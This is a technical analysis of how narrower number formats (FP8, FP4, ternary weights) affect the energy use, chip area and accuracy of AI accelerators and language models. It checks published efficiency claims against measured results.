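Text generation for a single user is the extreme case, because each weight takes part in only one MAC per generated token (roughly, a word or part of a word). *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) models Nvidia's H100 with 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ per bit of HBM traffic. At those values, a 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ to fetch and about 1 pJ to use. In this model, storing the weights in 8 bits would save almost half the energy, even if the chip converted them back to 16 bits for all the arithmetic.

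### Dally's account of Nvidia's gains

Dally charts the speed of Nvidia's chips over 12 years, from 3.94 trillion FP32 operations a second on the K20X in 2012 to 20,000 trillion FP4 operations a second on the B200, a gain of about 5,000 times. He attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 3 to the manufacturing process, 2 to sparsity and 2 to die size, which multiply to 4,800.

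The factor for number formats is the hardest to justify. In Singapore, Dally said that going from 32 to 16 bits cuts the energy per operation by a factor of four, going to 8 bits gains another factor of four, and going to 4 bits gains almost another. Three factors of four make 64, not 32. The energy tables support a factor of about 16 for the first two steps together, since an FP32 MAC takes 15 to 17 times the energy of an 8-bit integer MAC. The last step is less certain, but a rough estimate of 0.09 pJ for an NVFP4 MAC at 7 nm puts the total gain over FP32 at about 19. That estimate could be off by a factor of two, so the total gain could be 32 but not 64.

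Halving the bit width usually only doubles a chip's throughput. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured the B200 at 1,930 trillion operations a second in FP16, 3,851 in FP8 and 7,700 in FP4. Their rates for the older H200 exceed that chip's published dense peak, so the ratios between precisions are safer to use than the absolute rates.

Throughput doubles instead of quadrupling mainly because of operand bandwidth, the number of input bits that the chip can deliver to its matrix units in each cycle. A unit that multiplies an m×k block of numbers by a k×n block reads k(m + n) numbers and performs m·n·k MACs. If the numbers are half as wide, the same wires deliver twice as many, so the unit can double k and perform twice as many MACs. Doubling m and n instead would give four times as many MACs from the same number of input bits. But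 the chip would then need space and bandwidth for four times as many running sums, which do not get narrower.

Larger matrix units ease the problem. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that Intel's Gaudi chips, which have a few large matrix units instead of the many small ones in Nvidia's chips, need fewer inputs per cycle to keep those units busy.

Dally's factors also fit performance better than efficiency. His slides put the gain in efficiency at 1,250 times, so the chip's power must have risen about fourfold. A second die adds performance without reducing the energy per operation. Without the factor for that die, the others still multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain. A factor of 16 for number formats would bring the product close to that gain, although one of the other factors could equally be too high. The sparsity factor depends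 on the workload, since it applies only to networks with zeros in a pattern the hardware can skip.

A more basic difficulty is that each change's share of the gain depends on the order in which the changes are made. The INT8 matrix instruction in Dally's table takes 190 pJ including overhead. At 0.3 pJ per MAC, its arithmetic energy would correspond to about 530 MACs, so each MAC takes about 0.36 pJ including overhead. Going from one FP32 MAC per instruction to this instruction cuts the energy per MAC by a factor of 97. If the format changes first, it contributes a factor of 1.14 and the matrix instruction contributes 85. If the 64-MAC matrix instruction comes first, it contributes 6.8, and the change to INT8, with the larger instruction that it allows, contributes 14.

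### Checking the tables against finished chips

Dally's slides rate the H100 at 700 watts and 10¹⁵ dense BF16 operations a second, or twice as many in FP8. Dividing power by throughput gives 1.4 pJ per BF16 MAC and 0.7 pJ per FP8 MAC, with everything on the chip included. (The same slide claims 9 trillion operations per joule for 8-bit formats. Its own figures give 2.9 for dense and 5.7 for sparse operation.)

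A BF16 MAC with an FP32 sum takes 0.59 pJ in Google's 7 nm table, which is about 40 per cent of the H100's total energy per BF16 MAC. It would take somewhat less in the H100's newer process. If an MXFP8 MAC takes 0.16 pJ, as estimated earlier, arithmetic falls to less than a quarter of the FP8 total. On these figures, the energy for everything else also falls, from about 0.8 to 0.5 pJ per MAC, presumably because the chip moves half as many bits per MAC.

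These figures are best cases, because they assume every matrix unit is busy. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO* found that the H100 approaches 700 watts even at moderate utilization. At half its peak throughput and nearly full power, it would use almost 2.8 pJ per BF16 MAC.

Measurements of several formats on one chip are more informative. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tested the H800, a close relative of the H100. With FP32 sums, the chip performed 2.49 trillion operations per joule in FP16 and 0.97 trillion in TF32, or 0.80 and 2.06 pJ per MAC. TF32 is an Nvidia format that combines FP32's exponent with FP16's 11-bit significand and takes up 32 bits in the registers. It took 2.6 times as much energy as FP16, probably because each number has twice as many bits to move and the chip's fixed power is spread over half as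 many operations. A table of arithmetic energies would miss nearly all of this difference, because the multipliers do almost the same work in both formats.

The tables overstate how much accumulator precision affects energy use on the H800. By the 7 nm figures, an FP16 MAC should take 44 per cent more energy with an FP32 sum than with an FP16 sum, but the H800 used only 5 per cent more. Its matrix units may add at much the same internal width in both cases, and they don't normalise after every addition.

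The choice of instruction mattered more. Hopper's newer matrix instruction, which is needed for full speed, was on average a third less efficient than the older one. The input data also mattered, and random inputs quickly pushed the chip to its 350-watt limit.

The clearest evidence that the matrix unit matters more than the format comes from a method that replaces one FP32 multiplication with nine BF16 multiplications. It splits each 24-bit significand into three 8-bit parts and multiplies every part of one number by every part of the other. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that, for large matrices on Nvidia's GB200, this method was more than twice as fast as ordinary FP32 and did about 40 per cent more work per joule. Each BF16 MAC on the matrix units must therefore have taken about a thirteenth of the energy of an FP32 MAC on the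 ordinary units. In the 7 nm table, a BF16 MAC takes about a third of the energy of an FP32 MAC, so the simpler arithmetic explains a factor of about three, and the matrix units account for the remaining factor of more than four.

The same applies to the 13.3-fold advantage in operations per joule that *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines* (2025) reports for INT8 over FP32 on an RTX 5080, for 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. The INT8 work ran on matrix units and the FP32 work did not, so the result does not confirm the 15-fold ratio in Horowitz's table, even though the two figures are close.

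Verhelst and colleagues describe Neureka, a specialised 16 nm accelerator that allows a cleaner comparison. It always uses 8-bit inputs but accepts weights of 2 to 8 bits. Including access to its nearest memory, it performs 2.68 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit weights and 8.84 trillion with 2-bit weights. Reducing the weight width fourfold therefore cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 3.3. The saving is nearly proportional to the reduction in width because Neureka processes the weights one bit at a time. It is less than fourfold because some cycles do not depend on the weight width.

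For a model running on a whole graphics card, the saving can be much smaller. *FCDC* (2026) measured Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, generating text for one user on an Nvidia A40. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced energy per token by a factor of only about 1.3. The card draws about 70 watts when idle, regardless of number format. In a separate test of one part of the model, measured energy was 20 to 1,800 times the amount calculated from arithmetic and memory traffic, mainly because the calculation left out this idle power.

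### What published speedups include

Speedups are easier to find than energy measurements, but they also reflect other changes besides precision. In tests on 8-billion-parameter models, Nvidia reports that the B200 trained 1.32 times as fast with MXFP8 as with BF16, and 1.59 times as fast with NVFP4. The chip's peak rate is two times its BF16 peak for MXFP8 and four times for NVFP4.

If MXFP8 halves the time for matrix multiplication and changes nothing else, an overall speedup of 1.32 means that matrix multiplication took about 48 per cent of the time in BF16. The same calculation for NVFP4, with matrix multiplication four times as fast, gives 49 per cent. The two figures agree this closely partly by luck, because the NVFP4 run kept the last four layers in BF16 and processed twice as many examples at a time, which was possible because it used less memory. Still, if other work takes about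 half the time, even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would only double the training speed.

The research group Epoch AI finds that, compared with FP32 outside the matrix units, chips' peak rates are on average about 6 times as high with TF32, 11 times with FP16 on matrix units and 13 times with INT8. Most of the TF32 gain comes from the matrix unit. On the H100, for example, moving from ordinary FP32 to TF32 raises the peak rate 7 times, while each later halving of width only doubles it. The averages cover different sets of chips, so dividing 13 by 11 does not give the gain from FP16 to INT8. Epoch AI's figure of 59 times for INT8 on the H100 appears to include sparse operations, since the dense rates in its data give about 30.

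### Energy claims based on arithmetic alone

Some papers on new kinds of neural network divide one row of an energy table by another and present the result as an energy saving. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang et al., 2024) introduced BitNet b1.58, a language model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by such a weight leaves the input unchanged, reverses its sign or gives zero, so the hardware needs no multiplier. The paper estimates that, at 7 nm, matrix multiplication takes 71.4 times less arithmetic energy in BitNet b1.58 than in an FP16 model.

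That number follows from Google's table, in which an FP16 multiplication and addition together take 0.50 pJ and an 8-bit integer addition takes 0.007 pJ, a ratio of 71.4. But a long sum needs 32-bit addition, which takes 0.03 pJ and reduces the ratio to 17. Compared with an ordinary 8-bit integer model, which takes 0.10 pJ per MAC, the ratio is little more than 3. None of these ratios includes memory, instruction overhead or the circuit that applies the sign. Ma and colleagues also gave estimates for whole models, in which the advantage grew with model size.

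The method goes back to the original *BitNet* (2023), which estimated the energy of matrix multiplication from per-operation figures at 45 and 7 nm. *PokeBNN* (2021), apparently one source of those figures, argues that arithmetic takes most of the computation energy on machine-learning hardware. Based on the H100 figures, arithmetic seems to take less than half, and a smaller share as the formats get narrower.

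Measured savings for BitNet are much smaller. *1-bit AI Infra* (2024) compared bitnet.cpp, a program written for these models, with the general-purpose llama.cpp on an Apple M2 processor. With bitnet.cpp, energy per token fell by a factor of 2.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 3.013 to 1.068 joules, and by a factor of 3.3 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Removing the multiplications saves little on a chip that has no circuits to take advantage of it. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) notes that current GPUs are not designed for such models, and describes packing several weights into each 8-bit integer to save memory on them.

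*Addition Is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (Luo and Sun, 2024) proposes replacing floating-point multiplication with integer addition. The product of two significands 1 + x and 1 + y is 1 + x + y + xy. The method replaces the small term xy with a constant, so the hardware only has to add. The paper claims potential energy savings of 95 per cent for element-by-element multiplication and 80 per cent for dot products. Horowitz's table gives almost the same numbers. A 16-bit integer addition takes 95 per cent less energy than an FP16 multiplication, and replacing the multiplication in an FP32 MAC with a 32-bit integer addition saves 78 per cent.

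These percentages apply only to the arithmetic. A chip without a dedicated circuit for the method has to carry out each replacement with ordinary instructions, which add their own overhead. A chip designer would also compare the method with FP8, where the multiplier is already small. By the earlier estimate, an FP8 multiplication takes about 0.10 pJ at 7 nm and an 8-bit addition takes 0.007 pJ, a difference of about 13 per cent of the 0.7 pJ that an H100 uses for each FP8 MAC.

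## Judging how much further precision can be reduced

Nvidia's chips already multiply 4-bit numbers, and a 4-bit multiplier has little circuitry left to remove. An FP4 number has a 2-bit significand, so multiplying the significands of two such numbers takes only four one-bit products. The savings from a narrower format would depend mostly on the circuits that add up the products, how accurate models remain, and how much of a chip's energy goes into arithmetic.

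### The width of the sum

*MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration* (Zhao, Ao and colleagues, 2027) compares 126 combinations of formats for inputs, weights and scale factors. Each combination has its own generated circuit, so no design carries hardware for a format it does not use. All the designs have the same throughput, and the area and power figures are synthesis estimates for a 28 nm process. A system that multiplies FP8 numbers takes up 0.708 mm² and draws 64.5 milliwatts. The most efficient FP4 system takes up 0.606 mm² and draws 38.3 milliwatts. Moving from FP8 to FP4 therefore cuts power by 41 per cent but area by only 14 per cent, although the multiplier itself is four times smaller under the square rule.

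Much of the remaining area is the accumulator, which takes up 39 to 66 per cent of the arithmetic circuit in the five designs that Zhao and colleagues broke down. Its width depends on the range of the products as well as their number of significant bits. The product of an FP8 number and an FP4 number has at most 6 significant bits, but the largest possible product is 448 × 6 = 2,688 and the smallest above zero is 2⁻¹⁰. Adding four such products exactly takes 25 bits, including the sign. In this example, applying the scale factors adds 7 bits and aligning the result with a BF16 running sum adds 9 more, so the accumulator needs 41 bits.

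The same formula gives 39 bits for the sum of four products if both inputs are FP8 and 11 bits if both are FP4. Power-of-two scales need no extra digits, so with them the accumulators are 48 and 20 bits wide, respectively. Moving from FP8 to FP4 therefore narrows the accumulator by 28 bits, which is most of the width that came from the inputs. Going below FP4 would narrow it by at most 7 more bits, because even if every input were −1, 0 or 1, the sum of four products would need 4 bits and the accumulator 13.

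Chen and colleagues' model gave a much larger area saving, 46 per cent for NVFP4 over MXFP8. In their model, a whole group of products shares one FP32 accumulator, while Zhao and colleagues' circuit updates its running sum after every four products. Chen and colleagues' model also omits registers and format conversion. The energy savings are closer, at 45 and 41 per cent.

### Narrower accumulators and shared circuits

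The accumulator can also use fewer bits. *MIAO* (Wong, Rakela and colleagues, 2026) starts from a systolic array in which each row adds one product to the sum from the row above. The early rows handle smaller sums, so they need fewer bits. In a 16-row array with FP8 inputs, the first 11 additions keep 4 stored significand bits and the last 4 keep 5, compared with 7 in BF16. Wong and colleagues also choose smaller scaled values where this does not harm accuracy, which reduces the range the sums must cover.

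The table gives their results for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, across three array sizes. The savings are relative to an array that takes the same inputs but computes products and sums in BF16. The area savings are for the array alone, while the energy savings are estimated for the whole accelerator. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so an increase means lower accuracy.

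| Inputs | Area saved | Energy saved | Added perplexity, same inputs with BF16 sums | Added perplexity, everything in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32–35% | 24–33% | up to 0.5% | 1% |
| MXFP6 | 35–39% | 29–36% | up to 1.1% | 3% |
| MXFP4 | 35–39% | 26–36% | up to 0.9% | 17–18% |

The narrower sums degrade results only slightly, and almost all the degradation in the FP4 row comes from the inputs. The same settings raised perplexity by at most 1.6 per cent when used without retuning on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

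A saving of a third is probably more than a commercial matrix unit could gain this way. Wong and colleagues' baseline rounds and normalises the sum after every product, which leaves a lot to trim. A chip that already adds several products before rounding and normalising has fewer accumulators to narrow. *MFSA* measures how much area this combined addition saves. At equal throughput, a chain of separate multiply-add units is 1.5 times as large as one combined unit in BF16, 2.5 times in FP8 and 4.5 times in FP4.

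A new format also has to share the chip with the old ones, because current models mix them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, uses NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 in different parts of the network. Supporting additional formats takes fairly little extra area. Starting from an array for BF16 and FP8, *MFSA* adds FP32, FP16 and FP4 for 6.9 per cent more area. Adding three integer formats and the MX formats as well brings the total increase to 25.7 per cent. NVFP4 is harder to support than MXFP4, because applying its scales requires an actual multiplication. Adding both MX and NVFP4 to an FP8 and FP4 array takes 11.8 per cent more area and 7.3 per cent more power.

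### Accuracy when training in 4 bits

In 2024 *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al.) proposed a formula for how precision affects a language model's loss, the error that training tries to minimise. For a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens at a precision of P bits, it is

L = A·(f(P)·N)^−α + B·D^−β + E, with f(P) = (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Training at low precision has the same effect as training a smaller model, with f(P)·N parameters. If the cost of training is proportional to N·D·P, then each effective parameter costs an amount proportional to P/f(P). That ratio is lowest at the same P for every budget. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits, which would make 4-bit training possible but wasteful.

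*Quartet* (Castro et al., 2025) trained small models in MXFP4 and extended the formula. In its version, rounding in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, acts like having fewer parameters. Rounding in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, acts like having less training data. Both formulas imply that a developer can make up for low precision with a larger model or more data.

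Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*. They add error terms that neither a larger model nor more data reduces, and illustrate the forward-pass term with a single weight whose ideal value is ¼ but which the hardware rounds to a whole number. The loss is the squared distance between the rounded value and ¼. When the stored weight is just under ½, it rounds to 0, and training pushes it up. At ½ it rounds to 1, and training pushes it down three times as hard. The weight therefore keeps crossing ½ and rounds to 1 a quarter of the time. The average loss is 3/16, and more training never lowers it to the 1/16 that always rounding to 0 would give.

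A penalty of this kind stays fixed as the training budget grows, while the rest of the avoidable loss shrinks, so the best precision rises with the budget. Kim and colleagues' formula predicted loss more accurately than earlier formulas on runs it had not been fitted to, with up to 11 times less squared error. However, their runs stopped at 0.9 billion parameters and 36 billion tokens, so its prediction for large models is a long extrapolation. In one comparison, using NVFP4 raised the loss by 0.94 per cent in the forward pass alone, by as little as 0.32 per cent in the backward pass alone, and by 1.07 per cent in both.

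Longer runs show that 4-bit training works if some of the network stays at higher precision. NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The NVFP4 models had slightly higher loss than the BF16 models but similar test results. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three NVFP4 models scored 45.6, 52.8 and 52.2, against 46.0, 52.7 and 53.0 in BF16. Models that used NVFP4 in every layer diverged, meaning their loss stopped falling and rose out of control.

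Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best techniques from several methods and had the same problem. Their 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer was in NVFP4. When they kept the last 15 per cent of layers in BF16, it completed a trillion tokens of training with a loss less than 1.2 per cent above that of a BF16 run. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the gap was under 0.81 per cent. If the layers are equal in size and FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, keeping 15 per cent of them in BF16 reduces the speedup of matrix multiplication from 4 times to about 2.8 times.

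Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion training tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better early on. Short experiments with even narrower formats are therefore weak evidence that those formats would work in a full training run. Kim and colleagues' comparisons have the same limitation, since the longest used less than a quarter of that many tokens.

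### Accuracy when running a finished model

Converting a finished model to 4 bits usually degrades it more than training it in 4 bits. The 1.07 per cent increase in loss that Kim and colleagues reported corresponds to an increase of about 3.6 per cent in perplexity. When Zhao and colleagues converted four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to FP4, perplexity rose by an average of 45 per cent with power-of-two scales and 18 per cent with the best scale format they tried. In 6-bit formats, it rose by only 1.0 to 1.4 per cent.

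The FP4 system that saved 41 per cent of power also had the 45 per cent increase. Zhao and colleagues recommend 4-bit weights with 6-bit inputs and a finer scale, which limits the increase to 9.9 per cent. That system draws 51.6 milliwatts, 20 per cent less than the FP8 system, so limiting the increase gives up about half of the power saving. These results come from simple conversion of small models, and better conversion methods can preserve more accuracy. For instance, Cook and colleagues' NVFP4 versions of Qwen3.5 lost only about 2 points of average accuracy.

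Model size alone does not predict how much a narrow format will harm a model. In Wong and colleagues' tests, MXFP4 raised perplexity by 7.7 per cent for Llama-2-13B and 28.8 per cent for the slightly larger Qwen2.5-14B. In Kumar and colleagues' second formula, which covers converted models, the penalty falls with the number of parameters but rises with the number of training tokens. Consistent with this pattern, perplexity rose by 28.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.3 per cent for the older Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained on far less text. If the pattern holds, small models trained on a lot of text will be the hardest to run in very narrow formats.

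Compressing only the weights is easier, but it does not reduce the energy of the arithmetic. According to *MFSA*, DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts (sub-networks, only a few of which process each token) in FP4 and converts them to FP8 for computation. In most work below 4 bits, too, only the weights are that narrow. BitNet b1.58, for example, still has 8-bit inputs. Readers therefore learn little about the multipliers from a claim that a model "runs in 2 bits" unless they also know the width of the inputs.

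### How quickly new formats spread

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traces the formats that developers used for training. FP16 and BF16 each grew to half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become the standard for training around 2028, and 4-bit formats might follow later. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and developers of many recent high-profile models publish few training details, so the pace at leading companies could be different.

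Practice in 2026 is consistent with the projected date for FP8 to become standard, but does not confirm it. BF16 is still the standard against which Kim, Agrusa and their colleagues measure new methods, and Nvidia calls it "established". But Nvidia also offers ready-made recipes for both FP8 and NVFP4, and 4-bit runs have reached a trillion tokens two years before the FP8 date, so the two transitions now overlap. If the transition to 4-bit training also takes three to four years, starting from 2026, it would become common around 2030, and some developers may skip FP8. Developers are adopting lower precision faster for running models, as Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4 show, because they can convert a finished model without risking a training run.

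### The physical ceiling

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become at 4-bit arithmetic. They add the energy of switching transistors to that of charging wires:

E = Q·n + c·l·n·V²

Here Q is the energy per transistor switch, n is the number of switches per operation, c is the wire capacitance per metre, l is the wire length per switch and V is the supply voltage.

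The estimate of n starts from a 4-bit integer multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is 30. Control circuits and other overhead could raise that to 3,000. Q ranges from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Its lower limit is about ten times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit, because a transistor also has to be reliable. The voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 V, and the wire length from 12.5 to 190 nm, compared with about 240 nm today. At the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

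Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, or about 0.2 fJ each. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 10¹⁵ to more than 2 × 10¹⁶. The estimate leaves out off-chip memory. It also doesn't cover analog designs, optical designs, or chips that recover the charge from their wires instead of turning it into heat.

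The paper puts the ceiling about 200 times above the H100, but this assumes that the H100's FP16 operations would take a sixteenth of the energy in FP4. Real chips have gained much less from each halving of width. If an Nvidia B300 draws 1,400 watts at its dense FP4 rate of 15 quadrillion operations a second, it performs about 11 trillion operations per joule, and the ceiling is about 440 times higher. Nvidia's 5 nm test chip, at its lowest voltage, comes within a factor of 50 of the ceiling. Physics therefore does not limit the next few generations of chips. Most of the remaining improvement would have to come from lower voltages, shorter wires and less overhead, since the estimate already assumes 4-bit numbers.

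### What could follow FP4

Dally expects formats to keep shrinking. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he says that "you can go quite a bit less than four bits" and that he cannot discuss some of the methods because they will appear in upcoming GPUs. He expects the step after FP4 to be harder than the step from FP32 to FP16 was, but sees room for several more doublings of performance. NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes him as seeing "still substantial room to do better" on energy efficiency, but gives no figure for the limit. Dally has a commercial interest in this outlook, but he also knows about designs that outsiders have not seen.

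One of his examples is arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives common values shorter codes and can average less than one bit per value. It would help mainly with storing and moving weights, because a conventional multiplier can only multiply decoded numbers.

Logarithmic numbers store only a sign and an exponent, which can be a fraction, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. In Dally's example, their worst rounding error is 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for floating point. Adding logarithmic numbers is difficult, so Dally proposes keeping a separate running sum for each fractional part of the exponent, for example eight sums, and combining them once at the end. The method needs less circuitry for multiplication but more accumulators, which already take up more area than the multipliers in 4-bit circuits.

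### A bound on the remaining saving

If arithmetic uses a share s of a chip's energy, halving that share and changing nothing else cuts the total by s/2. Even if arithmetic used no energy, the total would fall by only s. The first two rows below use the earlier estimates for an H100 at full speed, and the third uses the model of text generation for a single user.

| Case | Share s | Saving if arithmetic energy halves | Saving if arithmetic is free |
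|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 42% | 21% | 42% |
| H100, FP8 | 23% | 11% | 23% |
| Text generation for one user, 16-bit | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Each further halving saves less. In the FP8 case, arithmetic would be 13 per cent of the new total after the first halving, so the second would save 6 to 7 per cent.

A narrower format usually also reduces the energy used to move data. If arithmetic takes a share s of a chip's energy and data movement takes a share m, halving the arithmetic energy and cutting the data-movement energy by a fraction r saves s/2 + r·m in total. Going from NVFP4 to a 2-bit format with the same scale factors would reduce storage from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per number, so r is 0.44. If a chip uses 20 per cent of its energy for arithmetic and 50 per cent for moving these numbers, the total saving would be 32 per cent. The chip would then do about 1.5 times as much work per joule,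 provided the model still worked in 2 bits.
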